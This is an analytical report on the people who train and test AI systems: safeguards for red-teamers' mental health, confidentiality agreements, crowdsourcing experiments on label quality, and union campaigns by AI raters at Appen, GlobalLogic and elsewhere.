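Pendse and colleagues looked for protective habits in four other professions that put similar strain on workers. Actors, for example, take steps to leave a role after a performance, a practice drama teachers call de-roling. A red-teamer could use a separate username for hostile personas, log out of it at the end of a session and think of the persona as a different person. She could then talk to colleagues about how it felt to play the persona.

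| Safeguard | Borrowed from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the role and debriefing | Actors | Professional practice; no trial with red-teamers |
| Varying the assignments and explaining their purpose | Therapists and social workers | Professional advice; no trial with red-teamers |
| Watching for personal warning signs and limiting exposure | War photographers | Professional advice; no trial with red-teamers |
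| Support from colleagues | Content moderators | A survey links it to lower distress among moderators |
| Blurring or greying images | Content moderators | Short trials with moderators and crowdworkers |

Pendse and colleagues do not report a trial of any of these safeguards with red-teamers, and without one it is hard to judge whether a safeguard works. In the survey of moderators, those whose employers offered mental health services had less distress, but those who used the services did not have significantly less distress than those who didn't. The services may not work, or the most distressed moderators may be more likely to use them.

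Low use of therapists is weak evidence that a red-teaming event was safe. The organisers of one event treated it as safe because nobody had used the on-call therapists, but Gillespie and colleagues object that people may avoid help because of stigma or because they don't realise they need it.

A trial need not be expensive. Kim and colleagues gave participants a guided breathing exercise and a debriefing, but collected the last distress ratings before either. They could have tested the exercise by giving a randomly chosen half of the group an ordinary rest instead and asking everyone for another rating afterwards. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of content moderators, calls for trials of this general kind, such as trials of changes to the pace of tasks, and mentions red-teaming as work with similar risks.

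Most of these safeguards cost little, so companies need not wait for trial results to offer them. A trial matters more if a company wants to use a breathing exercise as a reason not to shorten exposure or pay for proper care.

### What red-teamers may report

Confidentiality agreements explain much of the gap in the evidence. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), some of whom ran red-teaming at OpenAI and Microsoft, say in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that these agreements often make red-teaming opaque.

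Companies have a good reason to keep a working attack secret until they have fixed the fault, because publishing it would help people who want to misuse the model. But they could publish how many days the red-teamers had, whether managers overruled them, and how many known faults remained at release without revealing any attack methods. Gillespie and colleagues say it is not even clear how many of the problems red-teamers found have been fixed.

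Outside experts may also censor themselves. They depend on the developer for access to the model and for future invitations, and those rewarded mainly with prestige or the prospect of a job have a reason to be tactful. Employees have more job security, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment or raise concerns in public.

Before releasing their red-teaming dataset, Ganguli and colleagues considered the risk that critics could embarrass the company by picking out the nastiest examples, and the more serious risk that someone would use the data to train a harmful model. They released it anyway, and others can now see what the crowdworkers failed to test.

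Someone who tests a public chatbot without a contract isn't bound by such an agreement, but she may break the terms of use. The company could then close her account or sue her. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, whom Pendse and colleagues cite, proposed a safe harbour for this kind of work, a legal term for protection from liability for people who meet certain conditions. To be useful to red-teamers, it would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits, because a tester who loses her account can't keep testing.

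A criminal could abuse a safe harbour by claiming to be a researcher. Sensible conditions would limit this, such as requiring testers to report a fault privately first and to harm nobody while looking for it. But a safe harbour would not give outsiders access to unreleased models or free employees from their contracts.

Pendse and colleagues point out that confidentiality agreements may not cover feelings, so red-teamers from different companies might still be able to support one another. In practice, feelings may be hard to separate from confidential material, because it is difficult to explain why an output was upsetting without describing it.

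### Whether automation spares people

Automating the work would be the most direct way to protect red-teamers. An early example, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, 2022), used one language model to write test questions for another. The method found offensive remarks about particular groups and leaks of private training data, but the paper describes it as one tool "among many needed".

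Automation can also strengthen a small team. One red-teamer interviewed by Ren and colleagues used ChatGPT to multiply his test material, and the red team then began to lead exercises that the defenders had previously led. But 11 of the 15 red-teamers in their count had high hopes for automated tools without relying on them, and some called the tools inaccurate. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that complaint may be out of date. A more lasting problem is that software can make millions of attempts and still miss an approach that one person in 100 would think of.

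Gillespie and colleagues warn that automation may make the remaining human work less visible and divert money from the people who still do it. Pendse and colleagues add that those people may get the strangest and most disturbing material, because automated tools handle what is already common in their training data. People also have to label harmful content to train the tools.

Both sides can be right, because total exposure and exposure per person can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten people read 10,000 outputs a week, of which 1,000 are distressing, so each person sees 100 of those. Software then takes over 9,000 outputs, including 500 of the distressing ones. If the company keeps all ten people, each now sees 50 distressing outputs a week. If it keeps only two, each sees 250. In both cases, half of what they read is distressing, up from a tenth.

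In this example, automation halves total exposure, but it reduces the burden on each remaining worker only if the company keeps more than five of the ten. The objection is a reason to limit how much distressing material any one person sees in a week and to spend some of the savings on those who remain, not to make people read what software can handle.

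## Trials that gave workers a say in design and review

Companies usually decide how much distressing material a red-teamer sees, or what a rater's guidelines require, without asking the workers. In a few experiments published between 2016 and 2021, researchers let crowdworkers argue over labels, criticise draft instructions, review one another and influence whom they worked with next. The tasks were short and none involved chatbots, but the trials tested the idea that workers notice problems the client can't see, which also applies to raters.

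### Arguing over a label

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place. Under the task's rules, working somewhere did not count as living there, but holding national office did. Each worker gave an answer and a written reason for it, then read an earlier worker's argument for the opposite answer, if there was one, and decided whether to switch. Unlike GlobalLogic's raters in their consensus meetings, these workers did not have to agree with anyone.

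Workers who only gave answers were right 59% of the time, compared with 71% for those who went through all three steps. The second group was already right 66% of the time before reading any opposing argument, so more than half of the gain may have come from having to write a reason. But workers in the extra steps also earned 5-cent bonuses for good arguments and correct final answers, and the researchers could not rule out that weaker workers had dropped out.

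Bad arguments persuaded people too. In an early version, almost as many workers gave up a correct answer as corrected a wrong one. If a is the share of workers who are right at first, s the chance that someone who is wrong switches, and t the chance that someone who is right switches, then

accuracy after reading = a · (1 − t) + (1 − a) · s

If a fifth of the workers had switched regardless of the argument's merits, accuracy would have fallen from 66% to 60%. It rose to 71%, so arguments for the right answer must have been more persuasive. However, the right answer to every test sentence was "yes", so the trial can't show whether workers recognised better reasoning or whether "yes" was easier to argue for.

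Skilled writing made people switch answers more often. Arguments by the researchers changed 46% of answers and arguments by other workers changed 20%, but about the same share of switches led to the right answer in both cases.

Drapeau and colleagues therefore looked for workers who could weigh an argument, picking those whose explanations scored as more complex on a readability formula. These workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% after they reconsidered their answers. A vendor that copied this filter could exclude careful people who write plainly or in a second language.

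With these workers, the full procedure reached 84% accuracy. At the same cost per question, majority voting reached 58%, and a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers reached 64%. Buying more votes didn't help, because the majority answer, often wrong, was usually settled after three or four workers. The comparison somewhat favours MicroTalk, since the budget left out the cost of finding workers who passed the filter. The researchers had also chosen the 20 sentences because earlier workers had struggled with them, and workers would have little to argue about on easy items.

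In *Cicero* (2018), Chen, Bragg and Chilton had workers argue in real time. On the same kind of task, live discussion raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems. On a version of the word game Codenames, where each question has many possible answers, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. But two people have to be available at once, so a client may have to pay one of them to wait.

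Arguments can also reveal that the instructions are at fault. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) point out that screening out workers who do poor work doesn't help when honest ones read a vague guideline differently. In their method, workers label an item, explain their label if others disagree, and then review the others' explanations. The client can see which kinds of item cause disputes and decide afterwards how to label each kind. This produced good labels without detailed guidelines, but it cost more than ordinary labelling.

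*In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) reports that explanations alone did not improve accuracy in the Revolt trial. This conflicts with the gain MicroTalk's workers made before reading any opposing argument. Perhaps writing a reason helps more when workers have explicit rules to reason from, as they did in MicroTalk.

These steps take time. MicroTalk's workers needed a median of 25 minutes for 20 sentences, compared with 15 for workers who only answered. If a vendor added such a step without allowing more time, it could easily do more harm than good. In the earlier example, a rater with 15 minutes for a long answer could check six claims. If she also had to spend three minutes writing and reading arguments, she could check only four.

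### Trying out the instructions

Clients can check for unclear instructions by having a few workers try a task before the main work begins. In *Prototype Tasks*, Gaikwad, Chhibber and colleagues (2017) recruited seven clients who had used crowdsourcing platforms. Each client designed one task to classify websites by their stance on legalising marijuana, one to copy the answer to a search query from a web page, and one to summarise a video. A few workers tried each draft and commented on it. One noted that the summary instructions gave no length, and another asked what to do if a link was broken. One worker questioned the pay, asking "40min for 0.03$?" Nearly half of the comments concerned the interface and accessibility.

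The clients revised their tasks, and the researchers randomly gave new workers either the original or the revised version. The clients then compared pairs of results without knowing which version had produced them. They preferred the result from the revised version 51 times and the result from the original 31 times.

That result is weaker than it looks. The researchers' statistical test treats the 82 comparisons as independent, although they came from only seven people. If the correlation within each person's comparisons were just 0.1, the 82 would carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, and the result would no longer be statistically significant. The trial also had no control group of clients who revised their drafts without reading comments, and people often improve their own instructions on a second look, especially after seeing the first results.

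Pradhan and colleagues asked workers to find ambiguities in labelling instructions. If the task was to decide whether an image contained a dog, for example, it might be unclear whether a wolf, a toy or a wax model counted. Workers searched the internet for such images and gave each type of ambiguity a short name. The client labelled some of the images, and software added them to the instructions for the people who did the actual labelling. This improved accuracy in experiments with six image-labelling tasks on Mechanical Turk. Workers also did better with the ambiguous examples than with randomly chosen ones, so the benefit didn't come merely from having examples.

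A search like this can draw on many more people than a small pilot. If one worker in 20 would think of the wax model, a pilot with seven workers has a 30% chance of including such a person, while a search with 50 has a 92% chance. The client still decides whether a wax dog counts, so the workers only influence which questions the client answers.

Asking workers for comments costs a client little, but requiring comments doesn't ensure that they are useful. In an early study that Pradhan and colleagues cite, many workers submitted unhelpful text when they had to leave feedback, so the researchers made it optional. *The State of Pilot Study Reporting in Crowdsourcing* (2023) found that only 14 of the papers it reviewed (8.2%) mentioned a pilot to improve the instructions, and ten mentioned asking workers for open-ended feedback. Other researchers may have done so without reporting it.

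### Reviews by fellow workers

Check items only work for questions with known answers, but an experienced colleague can also judge whether a summary leaves out something important or an explanation is careless. In *Crowd Guilds*, Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016) built a reputation system that was modelled on medieval craft guilds and relied on such judgements.

Everyone in the guild started at Level 1. The system randomly picked about one in ten of a worker's tasks and sent each one, without her name, to someone a level above her, who scored it from 1 to 4 and suggested improvements. Her average over ten reviews decided whether she moved up or down, and higher levels came with higher recommended pay. Other members reviewed some of the reviews to discourage senior workers from marking unfairly.

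The researchers recruited 300 Mechanical Turk workers for two weeks and randomly assigned them to the guild or a control group. The control group also reviewed one another, but their reviews never reached the person reviewed and did not affect anyone's standing.

Guild members marked more strictly, giving an average score of 2.5, compared with 3.0 in the control group. Their scores also tracked accuracy on tasks with known answers more closely, with a correlation of 0.36 compared with 0.18. Review scores therefore accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy among guild members and 3% in the control group. The evidence for stricter marking is solid, but the gap between the correlations could be due to chance. Published figures for the guild's size range from 104 to 196 people, and the gap isn't statistically significant at any size in that range. Workers' approval rates on Mechanical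 Turk, which many clients use to screen workers, did not significantly predict accuracy.

It is doubtful that the guild made the work itself more accurate. In a regression, guild members were about three points more accurate than the control group (p = 0.07), but this compared workers with the same average review score. Guild reviewers were stricter, so a guild member who scored 2.5 was probably a better worker than a control group member with the same score, even if the guild had improved nobody. Each extra point of review score was associated with 4.1 more points of accuracy, so the half-point difference in strictness accounts for about two of the guild's three points.

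The guild's design funds reviews by charging workers 10% of their earnings, which is $1.50 an hour for someone earning $15. Some of this money would go back to workers who qualify as reviewers, but 151 of the 196 people with a published level were still at Level 1 when the trial ended. The researchers note that clients or the platform could pay instead.

Guild members also talked to each other differently because they could affect one another's standing. When a worker in the control group had problems, a colleague offered sympathy and hugs, while guild members were more likely to offer practical advice. One guild member complained that reviewers were "overly judgmental in order to show that they deserve" their level. A few others disliked depending on colleagues.

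Letting guild members define good work for themselves carries a less visible risk. If the senior members share a misreading, a junior member has to copy it to be promoted.

### Ratings with consequences

Reviewers also need a reason to be honest. A client who gives a poor worker top marks usually loses nothing, while a low mark may bring complaints. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2016) made ratings affect the person who gave them. Workers a client rated highly got early access to that client's next tasks, and tasks from clients a worker rated highly moved to the top of her list.

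The researchers tested Boomerang on 35 clients and 42 workers, randomly assigning them to use either it or ordinary ratings. After giving their ratings, participants privately picked the best of three workers or clients, ten times. The researchers then checked how many of these choices the ratings would have predicted. Random guessing would get 3.3 out of ten right.

| | Ordinary ratings | Boomerang |
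|---|---|---|
| Clients' private choices predicted, out of 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Workers' private choices predicted, out of 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Top marks given by clients, out of 21 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Top marks given by workers, out of 7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Clients' ordinary ratings were hardly better than guessing. Boomerang roughly doubled the advantage over guessing for both groups, though its ratings still failed to predict about half of the choices. Part of the improvement may have come from clearer wording, since Boomerang's buttons explained what each rating would do, while the ordinary ones offered only options such as "I like this".

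This experiment measured honesty, not label quality. A second one, with 12 clients, tested the effect of showing workers how often a client rejected work from people with ratings like theirs. The researchers report that clients who knew workers could see this judged more accurately which work to accept.

Honest ratings of workers could improve the data by raising pay for careful work. In the earlier example of comparisons at $3 each, a rater earned $15 an hour by rushing and $9 an hour by being careful. If top marks gave access to comparisons that paid $5, the careful rater would also earn $15 an hour. But this works only if the client withholds top marks from the rater who rushes. If the client inflates ratings, the rater who rushes also gets the $5 comparisons and earns $25 an hour.

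Such a system also gives a client more power over raters who disagree with it. A rater who expects to lose early access to work over an unpopular judgement has good reason to guess what the client wants. Munir and colleagues make a similar argument about workers who fear for their pay. Boomerang's measure would not detect this guessing, because a client could honestly prefer raters who flatter its opinions.

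The same research group at Stanford University ran the trials of Boomerang, Crowd Guilds and Prototype Tasks and built Daemo, the experimental platform behind them. Replications by people with no stake in Daemo would make the results more convincing.

### From pictures and sentences to chatbot answers

Most of these trials scored workers against known answers. When raters compare two chatbot responses, there is often no known correct choice, and Harvey and colleagues note that agreement among raters isn't necessarily meaningful for preferences. A trial with raters would therefore need another measure of success.

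Discussion should transfer best to the factual part of AI rating. A rater who finds that an answer about ibuprofen leaves out a warning for kidney patients can show a colleague the source. If they disagree about whether the answer is too chatty, discussion may only make their tastes look more alike. Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) criticise earlier trials for assuming that every disagreement can be resolved. They found that whether people can resolve a disagreement depends partly on why they disagreed. A developer that tries discussion should therefore keep each rater's first answer as well as the final one.

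Having a chatbot supply the counterarguments would be risky, although it would be cheap and remove the wait for a second worker. MicroTalk's workers changed their answers more often when an argument was well written, whether or not the change was correct, and chatbots can write well for either side. Munir and colleagues also report that annotators are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion from a machine than to do the work of disagreeing with it.

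Letting annotators help write guidelines is less novel than the crowdsourcing trials make it seem. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces data for language research, has its annotators label a batch, discuss the hard cases and agree on how to resolve them. It then updates the guidelines and repeats the process. Nine of the ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had both annotated data and managed annotation, so they could presumably fix instructions that confused them, which raters at outsourcing firms can seldom do.

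To test whether it should use raters' comments to revise guidelines, a developer could randomly assign raters to the original guidelines, a version the client had revised alone, or a version the client had revised after reading raters' comments. On factual questions, it could count how many planted errors each group caught. On matters of taste, it could check how well each group's choices predicted those of users who had never seen any guidelines. Comparing the two revised versions would isolate the value of the comments, which *Prototype Tasks* could not do.

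### Control that workers can keep

In all of these trials, the researchers decided how much control workers had. Crowd Guilds came closest to bargaining over pay. If more than 3% of the workers at one level rejected a task as underpaid, the system removed it for the whole guild. With 151 people at Level 1, five could have removed a task. But the feature was a prototype, and the researchers did not report its effect on pay or quality. The guild also had no leaders to defend the feature. Outside such trials, crowdworkers have used researcher-built tools such as Turkopticon, for rating clients, and Dynamo, for organising campaigns.

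A union contract could guarantee paid time for revising guidelines, or a fair appeal against a bad score, for years instead of days. Raters might criticise instructions more freely if they knew the client couldn't drop them for it. Meetings about the guidelines could also become a formality, or reviewers might go easy on colleagues they had known for years. A two-week trial among strangers can't reveal either effect. A contract might fail to improve ratings even if workers' comments reliably improve drafts, and it might improve them even though the evidence that Crowd Guilds made work more accurate is weak. A vendor that signed a contract could learn more by introducing the new rights on some randomly chosen projects a few months before the others and comparing error rates.

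## Unions, associations and strikes

Very few data workers have a union contract. Those who organise usually join looser groups, such as unions that employers don't have to bargain with, associations or online networks. These groups have won raises, won back the jobs of dismissed colleagues and, in one case, negotiated a ban on keystroke monitoring. No known agreement sets how long a rater may spend on an answer.

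### Why raters are hard to organise

Most raters work from home and know their colleagues only through chat channels that the company controls. Bringing everyone into an office would help a union, but many raters took the job because they can't easily work in one. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 34% of respondents reported a disability. GlobalLogic's July 2024 order for raters to return to the office affected disabled people and carers most, according to Outlook Business.

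Raters also leave quickly. The survey's respondents had been with their employer for a median of one year. If half the workforce leaves every year, only a quarter of the workers who start a union campaign will still be there when a contract is signed two years later. Some of the short tenures may only reflect recent hiring, but a union also has to persuade new recruits.

Confidentiality agreements make workers unsure what they may say, even to each other. GIZ (2026), the German government's development agency, studied data work in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa and found that these agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm. American law protects employees who discuss their pay, but a worker who has signed a long agreement and can't afford a lawyer may keep quiet anyway.

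People who do the same job may have different employers. GlobalLogic employs some raters directly and others through at least seven staffing agencies, and Google divides the work among several vendors. Fraizer points out that raters who want a contract would probably have to bargain at each vendor separately. Google could respond to a contract at one vendor by moving the work to another. The union organiser Shannon Wait calls this arrangement "a union-busting tool in and of itself".

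Platform workers may have nobody to bargain with. Fairwork, a research project that scores platforms on working conditions, found in 2025 that six of 16 formally recognised the right to organise, up from two a year earlier. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour* reports that none could show it was bargaining or sharing decisions with workers. Silva, citing a 2024 investigation in Brazil, reports that one platform Google used made workers give up the right to take legal action as a group. A platform can also leave a country suddenly. In March 2024, Remotasks, which belongs to Scale AI, shut down thousands of accounts in African countries.

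### Turkopticon and Dynamo

The oldest tools in this field help isolated workers share information. In the late 2000s, the researchers Lilly Irani and Six Silberman launched Turkopticon, a browser add-on for Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Amazon's site showed clients each worker's approval rate but gave workers almost no information about clients. Turkopticon displayed workers' reviews of a client beside its tasks, including whether the client paid fairly and promptly and whether it rejected good work.

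Turkopticon's reviews let workers avoid bad clients without confronting them. The reviews help the workers who read them more than they change how clients behave, because on a platform with hundreds of thousands of workers somebody else will usually take the task. But a client that depends on the fastest and most experienced workers has a reason to protect its reputation. Turkopticon later grew into an advocacy group, which AWU-CWA and TechEquity credit with winning improvements on the platform.

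Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere built Dynamo in 2014 to help Mechanical Turk workers act together. Workers proved that they had a Mechanical Turk account, then proposed and voted on campaigns anonymously. In one campaign, they wrote guidelines on pay and rejections for academics who use the platform. In another, they wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, asking the company to treat them as skilled people and not as cheap parts of an algorithm. The researchers found that campaigns tended either to stall because nobody took the next step or to break down into arguments, so somebody had to keep them moving.

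The guidelines are an early case of annotators setting terms for how clients should treat them. They were voluntary, and a client that ignored them risked only its reputation. The end of Mechanical Turk, which Krista Pawloski has written about, also leaves both tools without the one platform they were designed for.

Workers still help each other informally. One respondent described a man who had nearly $1,000 in his account when the platform suspended him and who got the account back two years later. The respondent said workers get through such cases by sharing information.

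### The raise and the dismissals at Appen

Google's American raters have the longest record of organising among people who judge AI output. Their union, the Alphabet Workers Union, accepts Google employees and vendors' staff. It had more than 1,400 members across Alphabet in January 2024. It has no right to negotiate a contract for most of them, so it relies on publicity, petitions and legal complaints.

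The union's first success for raters was a raise in January 2023, when pay for raters at the vendor Appen rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14 or $14.50, depending on the account. The union then held rallies on both American coasts and delivered a petition asking Google to apply its own minimum standards for contractors. In February, Appen told raters that their pay would reach $15 by the end of the year (Alba, 2023, *Thousands of Google contractors just got a raise after union protested*).

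The union estimated that up to 5,000 people would benefit and said the raises amounted to millions of dollars. That is plausible, since an extra 50 cents an hour for 5,000 people working 20 hours a week comes to $2.6 million a year. It is less clear whether the protests caused the second raise, because Bloomberg had also just published a report on the raters' pay. Appen did not comment, and Google said its suppliers set pay and benefits.

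On 31 May 2023 Appen dismissed six raters who had spoken publicly about their conditions. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, had also written to a US Senate hearing on AI. According to the Alphabet Workers Union, the six received an unsigned confidentiality agreement minutes before the dismissals. Appen cited "business conditions". Michelle Curtis, another of the six, replied that the company was hiring at the time and asking her colleagues to work more hours (Alphabet Workers Union, *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out*, 2023).

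On 14 June the union filed a charge against Appen and Google with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the American agency that enforces the right to organise. Nine days later Appen told the six workers that they would be reinstated with back pay, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). Engadget's *Layoffs hit Google Help contractors who unionized last month* also reported the reinstatement. The board had not ruled, so there was no legal finding of retaliation, but Appen's quick reversal suggests that it did not want to defend the dismissals.

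In January 2024 Google told Appen that it was ending all its contracts with the company on 19 March. The Alphabet Workers Union counted at least 2,000 affected workers in the United States and Canada and said they would get no severance pay (*Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation*, 2024). If the $15 rate began on 1 January, those who lost their jobs earned it for 11 weeks.

Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would give the work to new suppliers. There is no direct evidence that it left Appen because of the union. Google had been a client for years, accounted for about 30% of Appen's revenue and may have had many reasons to leave. Still, raters at other vendors could see that people who had won a raise had lost the work a year later.

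### The campaign at GlobalLogic

At GlobalLogic, raters started private chat groups in late 2023 and contacted the same union. About 60 had joined by early 2024, according to Outlook Business. That was about 3% of a workforce of around 1,800, far below the 30% support an American union needs to request an election.

On 21 January 2025, Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, and other members used the company's social channels to send all their colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic announced a "social spaces" policy that restricted the channels. According to Fraizer, the policy banned all use of them during working hours. According to Eidelson, the union alleged in its complaint that GlobalLogic banned discussion of wages but allowed other topics.

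The difference matters because an employer can sometimes ban all chatting at work, but if it allows chatting about films, American law generally requires it to allow chatting about pay too. A recording of a staff meeting supports the union's version. In it, a manager encourages raters to share jokes and memes but says it is not appropriate to share talk about "money and days off" with everyone.

Levario complained to Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, the day after the meeting. The head of personnel replied just before nine the following Monday, and by one o'clock GlobalLogic had dismissed Levario. He says the company cited a breach of the new policy. The union filed its complaint on 18 February. GlobalLogic did not immediately comment. Google said that it audits suppliers against its code of conduct and that Hitachi was the employer.

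GlobalLogic later dismissed two more people. One was Michael Bailey, a super rater. When managers increased his team's workload, he had remarked that it would be nice to have his laid-off colleagues back. At a disciplinary meeting, a manager told him that his efforts to "rally the troops" were doing harm. Bailey recorded the meeting with consent and posted the audio in a chat for union members, where a manager found it. The other person had warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

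The campaign continued after the dismissals, and membership tripled after Levario's. If membership was still 60 before then, it would have reached 180, or about one rater in ten. In April the raters published their pay parity letter to the heads of GlobalLogic and Google Cloud.

The restrictions may also have affected the ratings. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic then told content moderators not to ask each other too many questions, although it still expected 97% accuracy. Limiting questions hinders organising, but it can also stop workers confused by a guideline from asking the colleague most likely to know the answer.

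### The layoffs of August 2025

In August 2025 more than 200 of GlobalLogic's raters lost their jobs. According to Outlook Business's summary of a *Wired* report, workers said the company was punishing people for organising and replacing experienced raters with others on the lower of its two wage scales. Some also believed they were training the system that would replace them. Google told *Wired* that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for the workers' conditions.

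The evidence of retaliation is weaker here than in Levario's case. GlobalLogic had already laid off hundreds of people in early 2025, and people who expect layoffs have more reason to join a union, so organising and job losses would often occur together even if managers ignored the union. Counting the union members among those who lost their jobs would help. If one rater in ten belonged to the union, a random selection of 200 people would include about 20 members. Chance would be a very poor explanation for a figure of 60, although the company could still say that the members worked on projects that had ended.

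The legal complaints have moved slowly. NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), the record of the February charge, still listed the case as open in December 2025. Another charge filed that month, recorded in NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025), alleges coercive rules and retaliation. An open listing is weak evidence that a dispute remains unresolved, because NLRB's *Google LLC and Appen as Joint Employers* (2023) also lists the Appen case as open, even though the raters in that case got their jobs back.

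Even a ruling for the workers would be only a mild deterrent, because the National Labor Relations Board can order a company to rehire someone with back pay but can't order it to pay punitive damages. As far as is publicly known, GlobalLogic's raters have no union contract as of late 2026.

### The contract for Google Help

The Google Help team at Accenture, whose work is related to AI rating, announced a union in June 2023. The team writes and edits support material, and some of its members have worked on improving the answers of Google's search engine and chatbot. In July, more than 70% of a proposed bargaining unit of 118 people learned that they would lose their jobs, according to Fortune (2023). The union accused Google of retaliation.

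The workers who remained got a contract in December 2024, the first that the Alphabet Workers Union had negotiated. It guarantees fully remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay, and bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements. Union leaders hoped that other contractors would use the contract as a template, but Fortune (2024) noted that it covered only a tiny part of Google's workforce.

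Google was not part of the deal. The NLRB ruled on 8 April 2026 that Google must join the talks over a second contract, and Google said it would appeal (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling*). Google maintains that a vendor's staff are free to unionise but should bargain with the vendor. It said the same about YouTube Music contractors in Texas, whose jobs ended in 2024 after they unionised. Google and the contractors' employer, Cognizant, told Fortune (2024) that the contract had reached its planned end.

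### Moderators and labellers outside the United States

In Kenya, social media moderators and AI data labellers often worked for the same vendor, and sometimes the same person did both jobs. Richard Mathenge, who spent two years as an annotator and team leader at Sama in Nairobi, helped found the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. *Data Workers Organizing*, a documentary he made with former colleagues, describes the conditions that led to the union, whose demands include living wages, open recruitment, training and a role for unions in setting standards. According to Fraizer, some of the Sama workers who had labelled text for OpenAI and content for Meta lost their jobs when they tried to organise, and their dispute with Meta went to court.

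The Data Labelers Association, also in Kenya, is mainly for people who train AI. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to label pornography for eight hours a day and then work a second job writing messages while posing as AI companions. The work left him with insomnia and strained his marriage. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) lists the association's aims as better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. In February 2026 the association held one of its largest events, in a Nairobi park, to sign up members and help them tell their stories.

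An association can recruit freelancers who would find it hard to form a conventional union because they have no employer. That also means the association has nobody to sign a contract with. The code of conduct it wants, with guaranteed breaks, would take effect only if clients agreed to it or a government adopted it.

In Germany, employees can elect a works council. Employees at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus have done so, according to Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* ("Data workers behind AI join forces"). By law, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor performance, and the council also has a say in performance pay and health protection. On paper, this gives a works council more power over how a vendor times and checks work than any union of American raters has won. But the council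 has no such power over a client abroad that sets the targets, and freelancers on platforms can't elect a council.

Strikes are rare but have begun. Dachwitz mentions the first strikes by content moderators in Spain. In January 2026, staff of the outsourcing firm Covalen in Dublin went on strike. They work for Meta, and some of them train AI. They demanded union recognition, higher wages and better leave and redundancy terms. Silva does not report a settlement. The demand for better redundancy terms suggests that they expected job losses. Strikes are less effective in that situation because stopping work puts less pressure on a client that already plans to do without the workers.

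### Organising across borders

Vendors can move work between countries, so some groups now try to connect workers across borders. In April 2025, content moderators from nine countries, not including the United States, formed a global trade union alliance. The alliance soon published eight protocols for safe moderation.

The Data Workers' Inquiry does research instead of bargaining. Data workers choose their own questions, interview colleagues and publish the results as reports, films or comics. At least 19 people have taken part, in countries including Venezuela, Syria, Brazil and Germany. These workers can reach colleagues who would not talk to an outsider, and they notice things that a manager's survey would miss. One report, for example, describes Mechanical Turk's practice of paying people in some countries with Amazon gift cards. Because the accounts come from people with a grievance,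 they are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

The Distributed AI Research Institute and the Berlin organisation Superrr started Data Workers United in November 2026 with workers from Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States. More than a hundred people attended the online launch. One attendee asked how to organise where no community exists yet, and a Venezuelan worker suggested starting by talking to others and collecting information. The network plans to offer training and support labour disputes, and may hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

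Its money comes from a philanthropic fund connected with eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. Membership fees can hardly sustain a network of workers who earn a few dollars a day, but donors can change their priorities, a risk that a self-funded union doesn't face.

| Organisation | Who it organises | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Turkopticon and Dynamo | Crowdworkers, including annotators | Share information, run campaigns |
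| Alphabet Workers Union | Google's staff and contractors, including raters | Campaign and file complaints; bargain for a few groups |
| African Content Moderators Union | Moderators and annotators | Campaign for recognition and standards |
| Data Labelers Association | Annotators and other AI trainers in Kenya | Recruit freelancers, campaign |
| German works councils | Employees of companies that moderate content or supply data work | Veto some monitoring, negotiate on health |
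| Data Workers United | All data workers | Connect and support local groups |

None of these groups is specifically for red-teamers, though some red-teamers could join one because they are platform workers or vendor employees. At least one problem is particular to their work: they may not be paid for failed attempts. A former Outlier worker described being given two hours to make a model misbehave, with no pay for failure. If such a task paid $30 and always took the full two hours, a tester who succeeded 60% of the time would average $9 an hour. If the developer then improved the model and her success rate fell to 30%, she would average $4.50. She would do better to repeat old tricks than to look for a new fault, so pay for unsuccessful attempts would be a sensible demand that would also benefit the developer.

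### Automation and the power to bargain

A client can replace a vendor's raters with another vendor's or with a model, which limits what a union can win. For example, a raise of one dollar an hour for 2,000 raters who each work 20 hours a week would cost about $2.1 million a year. If the client could instead spend $1 million once to move the work to a new vendor, with equally good raters who work for the old wage, it would recover that cost in about six months. A union can win more if its members are hard to replace, for instance because they know complicated guidelines that take months to learn.

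Automation lowers the cost of replacing raters, who often help to build it. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to take their own jobs, and 52% believed they were training it to take other people's. A worker at Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, rated AI tasks that were about rating AI tasks.

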